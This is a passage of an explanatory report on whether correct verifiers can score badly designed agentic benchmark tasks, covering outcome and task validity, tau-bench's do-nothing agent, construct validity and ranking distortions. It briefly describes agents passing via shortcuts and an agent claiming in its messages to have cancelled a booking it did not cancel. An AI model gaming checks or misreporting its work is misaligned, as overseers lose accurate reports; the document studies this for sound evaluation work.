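# Can a correct verifier faithfully score a badly designed task? Task difficulty and the measurement of AI capability

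## What does a benchmark score claim, and what does the verifier check?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring attempts at them. Researchers give each task to an AI system, check the result, and report the share of successes, called the pass rate, as a measure of some ability, such as repairing software, finding security holes, doing mathematics, or operating a web browser. That ability is the target capability. A program or another AI model usually does the checking, since a benchmark run can involve thousands of attempts. In this report, "verifier" means any such program or model, which researchers also call a grader, a checker, or "the tests".

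Older benchmarks were mostly lists of questions with known answers. Many newer ones are agentic, meaning they give a whole job to an agent, a language model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps. The pass rate can mislead even if the verifier judges every job correctly, because the verifier checks only what the agent produced. Whether the agent needed the target capability to produce it depends on the task's design.

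### The parts of a task

In an invented example, a benchmark is supposed to measure the ability to find and repair a fault in unfamiliar code, and one of its tasks concerns a small web shop. The instruction is a paragraph of plain text: the command that exports orders to a spreadsheet puts some of them under the wrong date, and the agent should correct it so that every order carries the date in the customer's time zone. The files are the shop's source code and a database of past orders. The tools are a command line and a text editor. The environment holding the files and tools is a container (a sealed-off miniature computer that the benchmark can start afresh for each attempt) with two gigabytes of memory and no internet connection. The time limit is twenty minutes.

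Two further parts, the reference solution and the verifier, are hidden from the agent. The reference solution is the author's own repair, which changes seven lines. The author has run it to show that at least one solution passes. The verifier is a script that exports twelve test orders with the repaired code and compares each date with a stored correct one. It writes a 1 if all twelve match and a 0 otherwise.

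Real tasks look much like this. Harbor is a framework for running agents in containers. Its *Task Structure* asks for a text file with the instruction, a settings file that fixes the time, processors, memory and internet access, a definition of the environment, an optional solution script, and a test script that must write a reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. According to Harbor's *Overview*, the environment starts, the agent works in it, the verifier runs on what the agent has left there, and the framework aggregates the rewards over the whole benchmark. The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools and runs the test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, notes that evaluating "an agent" always means evaluating the model and its harness working together.

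*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines the main types of verifier across 17 widely used benchmarks. Unit tests run the agent's code on chosen inputs, as in the web-shop task. State matching compares the final condition of the environment, such as a database or a set of files, with the condition the task's author expects. Answer matching compares a word or number with a stored answer. A model judge is a language model that assesses the result, often against a written rubric. The web-shop task could instead have used state matching to compare the exported spreadsheet with a correct copy, or a model judge to read the seven lines. According to Anthropic, program-based verifiers are fast, cheap and reproducible but tend to reject valid answers in an unexpected form, while a model judge can handle varied answers but its verdicts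 can change from run to run and need calibrating against human graders.

Agents also vary from run to run, so benchmarks often repeat each task, and each attempt is called a trial. The usual pass rate, pass@1, is the chance that a single trial succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent passes a given task with probability p and the trials are independent, pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. With p = 0.75 and k = 3, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%.

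A single run also gives a noisy estimate of the pass rate. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on one coding benchmark and found that the single-run pass rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. More trials reduce this error, but they don't establish what a pass means or correct for bad task design.

### From "accepted" to "solved" to "capable"

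Anyone who reads a verifier's score of 1 as evidence of a capability makes two inferences. They first infer that the agent solved the task because the verifier accepted the result, and then that the agent has the capability because it solved the task. Likewise, anyone who reads a 0 as evidence against the capability infers from the rejected result that the agent did not solve the task, and from that failure that it lacks the capability.

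Zhu and colleagues attach a condition to each inference. Outcome validity holds when the result of the check truly indicates task success. Task validity holds when a task is "solvable if and only if the agent possesses the target capability". Write V for "the verifier accepts", S for "the agent solves the task" and C for "the agent has the target capability", and the two conditions are equivalences:

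- outcome validity: V ⇔ S
- task validity: S ⇔ C

An equivalence is two claims at once, so there are four ways to go wrong.

If V does not guarantee S, wrong work can pass. For example, if all twelve test orders come from customers in one time zone, an agent that adds an hour to every date gets a 1 but leaves the shop broken for customers in other time zones. If S does not guarantee V, right work can fail. The task's author might have worked out one of the stored dates by hand and made a mistake with the change to summer time. The reference solution may well contain the same mistake, in which case it passes and only agents that get the date right fail.

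Even if the verifier is perfect, with well-chosen orders and correct dates, S might not guarantee C. Suppose the task's author left a backup folder in the container, with a copy of the export code from before the fault was introduced. An agent copies the old file over the new one, and every date comes out right. The verifier is correct to accept this, since the shop now works. But the benchmark counts the pass as evidence of diagnosis, even though the agent diagnosed nothing. A shortcut is a route like this one, which leads to success without the target capability.

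In the other direction, C might not guarantee S. Suppose an agent can only see the fault by loading the order database, which takes eighteen of the twenty minutes. The reference solution avoids this delay because its author already knew which lines to change. An excellent programmer would run out of time with the dates still wrong, and the verifier would correctly give a 0. Zhu and colleagues classify the two problems by their effect on the score, with shortcuts producing false positives and impossible tasks producing false negatives. The web-shop task is not strictly impossible, only hard for a reason unrelated to finding faults in code, but its 0 looks the same as one from an impossible task.

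Researchers can test the first inference fairly directly by running the verifier on solutions whose status they already know. *VerifierBench* and *Veritas*, two recent projects on having AI systems write verifiers, both do this. *VerifierBench* (2026) labels each test case PASS or FAIL from the task's requirements before any verifier runs. The cases include the reference solution, valid variants that reach the goal in another way, ordinary errors such as partial solutions, and deliberate attacks on the check. *Veritas* (2026) starts from the premise that the verifiers released with benchmarks can be wrong. It certifies a task for its experiments only if the official verifier accepts the reference solution, accepts some candidate solutions and rejects others, and gives the same verdicts in three repeated runs. In addition, deleting any one of the verifier's checks must leave a gap that some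 candidate exposes, and people must adjudicate every verdict that contradicts the intended label. All of this work concerns V and S, so a verifier could pass all these tests in the web-shop task with the backup folder still there.

The two conditions are harder to separate than the notation suggests, because "solved" can mean two things. Suppose the verifier looks for the spreadsheet in a particular folder that the instruction never names, and an agent saves correct dates somewhere else and gets a 0. If "solved" means doing what the instruction asks, the agent solved the task and the verifier was wrong. If it means meeting the author's full list of requirements, the verifier was right and the task withheld information that the agent needed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts failed attempts by cause and uses two labels for this reason. An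 "evaluator false negative" is an outcome that satisfied the task but was rejected by the checker, and a "broken task" is one where the specification was infeasible, the stored reference was out of date, or the environment blocked completion. The missing folder could fall under either label. Even Zhu and colleagues classify one flaw inconsistently. An airline-booking benchmark passes an agent for doing nothing, which their introduction presents as a failure of task validity and their findings list against outcome-validity checks.

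As a practical test of whether a task is well posed, Anthropic asks whether two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on a result. It adds that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. In the folder case, either naming the folder in the description or having the grader search more widely for the file would fix the problem.

Both equivalences are also idealisations. Agents succeed on some trials and fail on others, and capabilities come in degrees, so no real task will cleanly separate systems that have the ability and always succeed from those that lack it and always fail. A reasonable statistical reading is that success should depend on the target capability and on little else. A task's validity depends on which capability the benchmark names. The slow database makes the web-shop task invalid as a test of diagnosis, but it would be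 a fair part of a test of working under time pressure. In testing theory, whether a test measures the thing it is named after is a question of construct validity.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that when a paper reports that an agent "achieves 82%" on a benchmark, the score does not establish that the agent has 82% of the intended capability. That conclusion requires a validity assessment, which nobody has made for the agentic benchmarks it examined. The same is true when a fixed program does the scoring, because applying a rule consistently does not show that the rule captures the capability.

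### Why agentic tasks have more places to fail

A multiple-choice question can also fail in both ways. The answer key may be wrong, in which case the verifier scores answers incorrectly. Or the key may be right, but a correct answer is poor evidence of the ability because the system guessed, which succeeds one time in four with four options, or because the question was in its training data. Little else can go wrong, since the system only reads a text and returns a letter.

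An agentic task also includes an environment for the agent to act in. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang's blog post on the checklist that Zhu and colleagues built from their two conditions, describes two difficulties that older benchmarks rarely faced. First, a code change or a long plan has no easy "gold" answer, which mostly weakens the first inference. Second, the simulated websites, computers and databases inside a benchmark are fragile. They can be buggy or out of date, and then an agent may find a way round the task or find it impossible, which weakens the second inference.

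In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) list the parts of an agentic task as the instruction, files, dependencies (outside software the code needs), tools, environment, reference solution and verifier. A failure can start in any of these, so the researchers argue that a pass rate alone cannot show whether the agent lacked the capability or the task was a poor test of it.

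Environment faults distort scores more when a task has more steps. Suppose an attempt needs forty commands, and each has a 1% chance of hitting a fault in the environment that the agent cannot get past. If the faults are independent, a flawless agent finishes only about 67% of the time (0.99^40), and the other third of its attempts would look like failures of ability. The test machine's resources can also affect an agent's score, because the agent installs software and runs programs on that machine. On a static benchmark, the machine that runs the model does not affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) concludes that two agents with different resource budgets and time limits are not taking the same test.

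Tools widen the other gap, between solving a task and being capable. An agent with a command line can search every folder in the container, read a project's history, or install a package that already does the job. Benchmark authors can't just remove these powers, because they are often part of the ability under test. A good programmer, for example, looks through old versions of a file. So whoever writes the web-shop task, unlike someone writing a multiple-choice question, has to foresee what a resourceful agent might find.

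Such environments are hard to keep running. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, gives the example of OpenAI testing its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks. OpenAI ran only 477 of the tasks because of infrastructure problems.

### What depends on the scores

Developers act on benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the benchmark had become a standard metric in the releases of leading models, and that tracking coding capabilities is part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling models that could do severe harm. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that benchmark results inform its deployment and safety decisions, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments a developer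 makes for treating a system as safe to release. Flawed evaluations can also misdirect research. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues observe that once a benchmark accepts a task as a frontier task, developers treat it as a target for future systems, so a brittle task draws effort that should have gone to a sound one.

Whether a flaw in a task raises or lowers the score matters for safety. A shortcut in a coding benchmark makes a system look more useful than it is, and customers will find that out. An unfair obstacle in a test of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, makes a system look harmless. The verifier correctly records a 0, but the developer may rely on that score and release the system with weaker safeguards.

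## Can a perfect verifier make up for a badly designed task?

It cannot, and the reason is mostly arithmetic. For any given AI system, a benchmark's tasks fall into two groups. Let t be the share of tasks for which the system's target capability is sufficient. This is the number that the benchmark is supposed to report. The remaining share, 1 − t, needs more of the capability than the system has. Now let h be the chance that the system fails a task from the first group anyway, for a reason unrelated to the capability, such as a missing file or a tight time limit. Let g be the chance that it succeeds at a task from the second group, through a shortcut or a lucky guess. The expected share of solved tasks, s, is then

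s = t(1 − h) + (1 − t)g

A perfect verifier accepts every solved attempt and no others, so s is also the expected score.

A system with t = 0.6 scores 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 on a benchmark with obstacles but no shortcuts (h = 0.25, g = 0). On a benchmark with shortcuts but no obstacles (h = 0, g = 0.38), it scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.38 = 0.752. Its ability is the same in both cases, but it gets 45% on one benchmark and 75% on the other, even though neither verifier makes an error.

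The two faults can also cancel. With t = 0.6, h = 0.25 and g = 0.375, the score is exactly 0.6, although 15% of the tasks produce an undeserved failure and another 15% an undeserved pass. A score of 45% could come from t = 0.45 on flawless tasks, from t = 0.6 with h = 0.25 and g = 0, or from t = 0.2 with h = 0 and a g of about 0.31. Nobody can calculate t from s without separate information about h and g.

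Real verifiers do make mistakes, so let a be the chance that the verifier accepts an unsolved attempt and b the chance that it rejects a solved one. If both rates are the same for every attempt, the expected score becomes

v = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

If the verifier's error rates, a and b, are zero, then v = s. But s still depends on h and g, which the error rates don't affect, so a perfect verifier does not make v equal t.

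| Faults in the tasks | t | h | g | Score with a = b = 0.1 | Score with a = b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.460 | 0.450 |
| Shortcuts only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.702 | 0.752 |
| Both, in balance | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.580 | 0.600 |

When the tasks contain only obstacles or only shortcuts, perfecting the verifier moves the score further from 0.6. Equal error rates pull every score towards one half, and here that pull happened to offset part of the error the tasks introduced. Perfecting the verifier can therefore bring a score closer to the share of solved tasks but further from the capability. This is no reason to keep a faulty verifier, since its errors will do harm elsewhere.

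Published corrections for verifier error do not account for how well the tasks are designed. For BIRD, a benchmark in which systems turn plain questions into database queries, Zhu and colleagues estimate the true success rate as e + (1 − 2e)p₀, where e is the share of wrong reference queries, which they put at 11.65%, and p₀ is the measured score. This formula estimates how often the system solved the tasks, so when e is zero, it returns the measured score even if the tasks are badly designed.

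### τ-bench and the agent that does nothing

The 0.38 in the example comes from a real benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether an agent can serve customers while following a company's rules. A language model plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. The agent talks to this customer, uses tools to read and change the company's database, and has a written policy to follow. The airline part has 50 tasks over a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. An attempt passes if the final database is identical to the one that the task author's reference actions produce, and if the agent's messages contain all the text the task requires.

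Comparing two databases requires no subjective judgment. Yao and colleagues call their evaluation "faithful", and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends the benchmark partly for its "unambiguous success criteria". Yao and colleagues also ran an agent on each draft task, read the conversation, and reworded the customer's script until they were confident that only one outcome was possible. For the retail part, they ran every task more than 40 times and inspected those with zero or low success. That procedure is good at finding tasks that are unfairly hard, but it would not have drawn their attention to tasks that are too easy to pass.

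In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer deliberately asks for something that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the ticket, sees that the fare rules out a refund, and refuses. Refusing leaves the database unchanged, so the correct final database is the original one, and these tasks list no required text either. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns immediately without saying or doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models that Yao and colleagues tested, had passed 35.2% of the airline tasks. In a talk on the same work, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu compares the do-nothing agent with a later model, o3-mini-high, which reached 35%.

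The empty agent does even better on reliability. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all of k attempts, to find out whether agents are consistent enough to deploy. An agent that never acts is perfectly consistent, so its pass^k on the airline tasks stays at 38% as k rises, while GPT-4o's can only fall. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that prints the whole database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks, one more task than the empty agent, because the required text in that extra task was a string from the database.

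In the formula, the empty agent has t = 0 and g = 0.38, so it scores 0.38. The value of g depends on how an agent behaves as well as on the task. When Yao and colleagues removed the airline policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, well below the 38% scored by an idle agent that also lacks the rules. On forbidden requests, a cautious agent passes where an eager one fails, even if both know equally little about ticketing. Some of GPT-4o's passes may have come this way, but its score doesn't show how many.

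The fault also persisted in the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench. *Veritas* ran empty attempts on it and found 24 airline tasks whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged. The empty attempt received full marks on 23 of them.

### What "perfect" can mean

People who hope a better verifier will fix a benchmark may mean different things by "better". At a minimum, the verifier correctly applies the pass condition the author wrote. τ-bench already has such a verifier, since its program compares the databases correctly every time. But this kind of verifier doesn't fix any faults in the task's design. In the web-shop example from the previous section, it would still accept a repair that works in only one time zone if the author's test orders all come from that zone. It would also still reject a correct spreadsheet saved in the wrong folder when the instruction never names the right one.

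A correct verifier also enforces the task author's own reading of an ambiguous rule. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines the τ²-bench policies clause by clause for places where the text supports more than one action. One clause allows the agent to offer compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a reservation. Agents tend to conclude that the customer must change or cancel first, so they withhold the payment. The reference solution follows the lenient reading and pays. Three models attempted each task four times. They passed one task that depends on this clause once in twelve attempts, and never passed another. The verifier applied the author's condition correctly in every case.

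Cao identified seven airline tasks out of 50 with this kind of problem. The average success rate was 37% on these seven and 51% on the others. That gap alone doesn't prove much, because the seven might just be harder. But Cao points out that GPT-5, the strongest of the three models on the other tasks, dropped the most on these seven, by about 32 percentage points. If the tasks were merely harder, it should have dropped the least. This evidence is fairly thin, because GPT-5 made only 28 attempts at the seven tasks. The wording of the policy is better evidence, and so is the fact that the maintainers of the next version, τ³-bench, independently revised all seven, along with 22 other airline tasks.

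A more ambitious verifier would accept any result that meets everything the instruction implies and reject any that does not, whatever the task's author had in mind. In the web shop it would test orders from every time zone, and it would find the spreadsheet wherever the agent had reasonably saved it. On Cao's tasks it would have to accept each defensible reading, as Cao recommends when a policy really is ambiguous. This would end the unfair failures, but if paying and refusing both pass, the task no longer measures whether the agent understands the compensation rule. Restoring that measurement requires rewriting the policy, which is part of the task.

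τ³-bench revised its tasks by changing the customers' scripts and the reference actions, but it left the policy unchanged. According to Cao, two tasks that depend on the same unclear clause now have opposite correct answers. In one, the agent may upgrade a basic ticket to make it changeable, and in the other it must refuse. The retail part of τ²-bench has a neater remedy that doesn't involve the verifier. Its policy also has gaps, but Cao found no affected tasks there because the tools reject the disputed actions.

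Even a verifier that follows the instruction perfectly doesn't remove a task's obstacles and shortcuts. If a task is impossible, like the unsolvable puzzles discussed later, there is no correct result to accept. In the web shop, the verifier still correctly gives a 0 to an agent that runs out of time because of the slow database and a 1 to an agent that copies the old file from the backup folder.

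Only a verifier that could detect the capability itself would score these cases correctly. By definition, it would make up for any design fault, but it would no longer be a check of outcomes. Suppose one agent finds the fault in the export code and restores the original lines, while another copies the same lines from the backup. Both leave identical files, so a verifier that reads only those files must give both agents the same verdict. To tell them apart, it needs at least the trajectory, the record of each agent's messages and tool calls.

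Trajectories can mislead, though. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, so *Veritas* has its verifiers trust the database over the trajectory whenever both bear on a requirement. Trajectories also help less with obstacles than with shortcuts. When an agent runs out of time while the database loads, its trajectory shows where the time went, but not whether the agent would have found the fault with another twenty minutes. To answer that, a verifier would have to predict how the agent would do on a different task, one without the slow database, and the obvious way to check the prediction is to build that task and run the agent on it. So part of what people would want from a capability-detecting verifier calls for a better task instead.

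### Is the free pass a fault of the task or of the verifier?

Zhu and colleagues classify the do-nothing passes under both task validity and outcome validity. Their detailed scoring gives τ-bench full marks on all ten task-validity items, including the one for exploitable flaws in the implementation, but they count a do-nothing pass against WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, on that same item. In his talk, Zhu uses τ-bench as the counter-example to the claim that success implies capability, but he calls the empty run a "false success", which sounds more like a verifier's error. *Veritas* counts the same behaviour in τ²-bench among the defects of official verifiers.

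These descriptions can all be correct because they use different definitions of solving the task. If solving it means leaving the database in the right state, the empty agent solved it, the verifier was right, and the fault lies in a task that anyone can solve by ignoring the customer. If solving it means giving the customer a justified refusal, the empty agent did not solve it, and the verifier was wrong to pass it. The program, the database and the 38% are the same under both definitions. In the notation of the previous section, V does not guarantee C, and the definition of S only determines whether the inference fails between V and S or between S and C.

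To that extent the boundary is a choice of description, but the choice has limits. A useful test is whether any verifier could separate good attempts from bad ones using only what the agent leaves behind. For τ-bench, a verifier could partly do this. If the task author required a message telling the customer that the ticket is non-refundable, the empty agent would fail. But an agent that sends this message to everyone who asks for a refund would still pass, because on a forbidden request it leaves behind the same message and the same database as an agent that knows the rules.

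The author could go further and require the agent to look up the ticket first. τ²-bench's verifier can check for expected tool calls, although *Veritas* found that these tasks do not use this check. But an agent that looks up every ticket and refuses every refund would still pass. Catching that agent requires changing the tasks. For example, the author could pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical permitted one and award a pass only when the agent handles both correctly. So some of the fault lies with either the verifier or the task, depending on how one defines success, and the rest lies with the task under any definition that considers only the result of a single attempt.

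The distinction matters mostly for repairs. A builder who treats the free passes only as a verifier problem will add a required sentence and may well stop once the empty agent's score drops to zero.

### The reply that a score describes only its own task

The best defence of a flawed benchmark is to claim only that its score measures how often a system succeeded at these particular tasks, as written, with this harness and these limits. On this view, anyone who infers a general ability from the score is responsible for that mistake. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues partly take this view in their audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs, where they treat every score as conditional on the recorded task, harness, verifier and environment. The defence is hard to fault as a statement about scores. For example, GPT-4o did satisfy τ-bench's airline checks 35.2% of the time.

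However, the reply redefines the target capability as whatever it takes to pass. Under that definition, t equals s, h and g are both zero, and task validity holds for every benchmark, including the broken ones. The empty agent then has more of τ-bench's airline "capability" than GPT-4o, though nobody set out to measure that. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues do not use the reply to excuse badly designed tasks. They write that a better verifier "still scores the task as authored", which leaves open whether the task supports the claim people want to make with it.

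Benchmark authors rarely keep to the modest reading. Yao and colleagues introduce τ-bench as a measure of how well agents deal with users and follow policies, and they conclude that current agents lack the consistency and rule-following that real applications need. That is a claim about capability, and it holds only if h and g are small. They have some evidence about h from reading 40 failed GPT-4o attempts in a run of 115 retail tasks. They traced four of the failures to typos or ambiguities in the customer's script and fixed the scripts. If those four attempts had passed, GPT-4o's score on that run would have been 68.7% instead of 65.2%, so faulty scripts were a minor problem there. But reading failed attempts can only reveal undeserved failures, because free passes are counted as successes.

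Yao and colleagues also offer a narrower version of the defence. They suggest that agents should learn to cope with simulated customers who are sometimes vague, forgetful or bad at arithmetic, because real customers are too. This moves a difficulty out of h and into the target capability. That is reasonable if the benchmark claims to measure the handling of difficult customers as well as rule-following, and if real customers are confusing in roughly the same ways as a language model playing one. The defence doesn't justify the free passes, since no airline wants an agent that leaves its customers without an answer.

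The modest reading does suit one common use, which is rerunning the same tasks after each change to an agent to check whether something broke. A sudden drop in the score is informative even when nobody is sure what the tasks measure. A rise is harder to interpret, because a new version that has only become more reluctant to act will pass more of the τ-bench tasks in which the user requests something forbidden, without having learned any rules about tickets.

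## How does difficulty unrelated to the target capability distort scores and rankings?

A benchmark that mismeasures every AI system's capability might still rank the systems correctly. If so, anyone who only wanted to know which of two models is better could ignore most of its faults. Whether the ranking is correct depends on how evenly the irrelevant difficulty affects different systems. Psychologists and educational testers faced the same problem with human test takers, and most of the useful concepts come from them.

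### Construct validity

An employer who tests how well applicants handle blocks wants to predict who will be a good worker, and he can check the test by waiting to see whether high scorers do well on the job. A test of anxiety can't be checked this way, because nobody can observe anxiety directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to defend such a test. It defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that shows up in test performance. Construct validation means justifying the claim that a score measures that attribute.

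Their example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.) That number is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a rival explanation is that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also take the news badly.

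Cronbach and Meehl then suppose that X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, but hardly at all with social class, career aims or values. The first two correlations are convergent evidence, because X agrees with other measures of the same thing. The weak correlations are discriminant evidence, because a test of ambition should have correlated more strongly with some of those variables. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. For example, when two tests of one construct disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct.

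Cronbach and Meehl also explain why test users usually treat a score as describing more than performance on the test itself. A counsellor has to predict how a client will behave in situations where nobody has measured how test scores correlate with behaviour, so they need a general notion such as anxiety. A company choosing a model to maintain its software is in the same position, because its code isn't in the benchmark.

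### Irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two threats to construct validity, drawing on his 1989 account. Construct underrepresentation means the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means the test is too broad, so some of the differences between people's scores reflect something other than the construct. He thinks every assessment suffers from both.

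A coding benchmark made up entirely of date errors like the web shop's would underrepresent software repair, even if each task were flawless. Reducing one threat can worsen the other. For example, deleting every task with a fragile environment removes some irrelevant difficulty, but may leave only tasks that involve small, self-contained programs.

Messick divides irrelevant variance into irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness. His example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading. In a mathematics test, a pupil who can work out percentages but has never met the word "discount" could fail a word problem about one. That pupil's mathematics score would be too low, while a fluent reader's would be unaffected. Irrelevant easiness comes from stray clues in a question, or from material that some people already know, such as a reading passage that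 a pupil has read before. Shortcuts in AI tasks are a form of irrelevant easiness.

What counts as irrelevant is often contentious, and Messick argues that it depends on how someone wants to interpret the score. Skill at explaining mathematics might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics counted it as part of a broader construct called mathematical power. Similarly, a knowledge test's reading load is relevant when an employer uses the test to predict success in a job that involves reading. Messick considers the question especially important for realistic simulations, where people rely on contextual clues that may or may not belong to the construct. Agentic benchmarks are simulations of this kind.

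Irrelevant variance doesn't average out over repeated tests, because the same person meets the same obstacle each time. Testers call this systematic rather than random error. Haladyna and Downing's (2004) taxonomy of such errors lists test anxiety among the most common sources, according to *How Do Men and Women Perceive a High-Stakes Test Situation?* (Leiner, Scherndl and Ortner, 2018).

Leiner and colleagues studied the effect of test anxiety among 747 applicants to a private Austrian medical school, who filled in a questionnaire straight after a four-hour aptitude test. They tested whether an applicant's sex affects test anxiety, and whether anxiety in turn affects the result. How applicants perceived the situation did not directly predict their results, but it changed the strength of anxiety's effect. The evidence is modest because the questionnaire was brief and applicants who had just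 struggled through the test might have reported more worry for that reason. A medical school could also argue that coping with pressure is part of the aptitude it wants.

The way an exam is set up and run can also introduce error. *Designing and validating a scale for evaluating the sources of unreliability* (Nikmard, Tavassoli and Pourdana, 2023) reviews influences such as noise, badly written instructions, insufficient equipment and unfamiliar question types. The researchers then surveyed 312 people who had taken an Iranian university entrance exam. The paper classifies all these influences as sources of unreliability, meaning inconsistent results. But a badly written instruction that misleads the same candidates at every sitting produces consistent results. Similarly, rerunning an AI agent in a container with too little memory can produce consistent results that are distorted by the memory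 limit.

*Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* recommends designing tests to minimise irrelevant variance, for instance by simplifying instructions and removing stray cues, or else controlling for it statistically. Statistical control requires an assumption about how the target skill and the irrelevant one combine.

### Two ways for skills to combine

In a compensatory model, a surplus of one skill can make up for a lack of another. The chance P that a system succeeds at a task is

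P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

Here θ₁ is the system's level of the target skill and θ₂ is its level of an irrelevant skill, where 0 is average for both. The positive weights a₁ and a₂ describe how much the task depends on each skill, and d is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5.

On a task with a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.5 and d = 0, a system with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −2 succeeds half the time, because its weighted skills sum to zero. A system with only average target skill, θ₁ = 0, but with θ₂ = 2 succeeds 73% of the time. Two units of the irrelevant skill make up for one unit of the target skill, however low the target skill is. Even a system with θ₁ = −2 succeeds 88% of the time if its θ₂ is 8. This describes a shortcut reasonably well. In the web-shop task, an agent that is good enough at searching folders will find the backup copy and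 needs no skill at diagnosis.

Other tasks need both skills, and then a product is a better description:

P = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the chance that the system manages the part of the task that needs the target skill, and P₂ is the chance that it manages the irrelevant part. Multiplying them to get P assumes that, for any given system, success on one part is independent of success on the other. P can't exceed the smaller of the two. An agent that gets past the slow database only half the time can't score above 50%, even if it diagnoses every fault. Someone comparing successive versions of the agent might mistake this ceiling for a limit on its ability to diagnose faults. 1 − P₂ corresponds to h in the single-score formula from the previous section but, unlike h, can differ between systems.

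Many real tasks fall between the two models. Strong mathematical skills make up for some weakness in reading, but not for an inability to read. For example, a pupil who doesn't know what a discount is might still guess from the numbers that the problem calls for a percentage.

### When flawed tasks still rank models correctly

Suppose model A has a P₁ of 0.9 and model B a P₁ of 0.6, so A is better at the target skill. Their expected scores on tasks that need both skills also depend on P₂.

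| Irrelevant skill (P₂) | Score of A | Score of B | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks don't need it | 0.90 | 0.60 | Correct |
| 0.5 for both | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | Correct |
| 0.5 for A, 0.9 for B | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | Reversed |

The people who defend flawed tasks as good enough for ranking are therefore right when the irrelevant difficulty is equally hard for every system. In the product model, it then lowers all scores by the same proportion and doesn't change their expected order. The compensatory model also preserves the order, since two systems with equal θ₂ can differ only through θ₁. But the order reverses once B's advantage in the irrelevant skill outweighs A's advantage in the target skill. In the product model, A is 1.5 times as likely as B to succeed at the target part, so B overtakes A when it is more than 1.5 times as likely to succeed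 at the irrelevant part. If A's P₂ is 0.5, B's must be above 0.75.

Even a shared obstacle makes a correct ranking less likely, because it shrinks the gap between scores. If two models whose target skills would let them solve 90% and 80% of tasks each attempt 100 tasks once, the weaker one will match or beat the stronger one by chance in about 3% of benchmark runs. If an unrelated obstacle also stops each model half the time, their expected scores fall to 45% and 40%, and the weaker model will match or beat the stronger one in about a quarter of runs.

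However, few benchmarks have the same fault in every task. If only a share q of the tasks needs the irrelevant skill, the expected score is P₁(1 − q + qP₂). In the last row of the table, A has P₁ = 0.9 and P₂ = 0.5, and B has P₁ = 0.6 and P₂ = 0.9. B then outscores A only if more than 77% of the tasks have the fault, which supports the defence, at least for models this far apart in the target skill. But if B's P₁ is 0.85 instead of 0.6, B outscores A once more than 14% of the tasks have the fault. A moderately flawed benchmark can probably separate weak models from strong ones, but it is much less reliable for finding the best of the leading models, which is what people often want from a ranking.

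A correct ranking is also not always enough. Deciding on safeguards for a dangerous capability requires knowing its level. If an obstacle shared by all models cuts a score from 0.9 to 0.45, the score understates that level even when the ranking is correct.

Unrelated difficulty also distorts comparisons over time. Suppose model B starts with a P₂ of 0.5 and its developer raises this to 0.9, perhaps by training it to use the benchmark's command-line tools. B's score rises 80%, from 0.30 to 0.54, while its target skill stays at 0.6. The new score is the better measurement because it is much closer to 0.6. But the increase is misleading, because anyone plotting B's scores would see what looks like rapid progress in a skill that hasn't changed.

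An unfamiliar format can also distort school test scores. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) notes that becoming familiar with a test's format can raise pupils' invalidly low scores to valid higher ones, much like removing an obstacle from a benchmark. But it warns that practising on the actual test questions undermines validity, as adding a shortcut to a benchmark would.

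### What correlations between benchmarks can show

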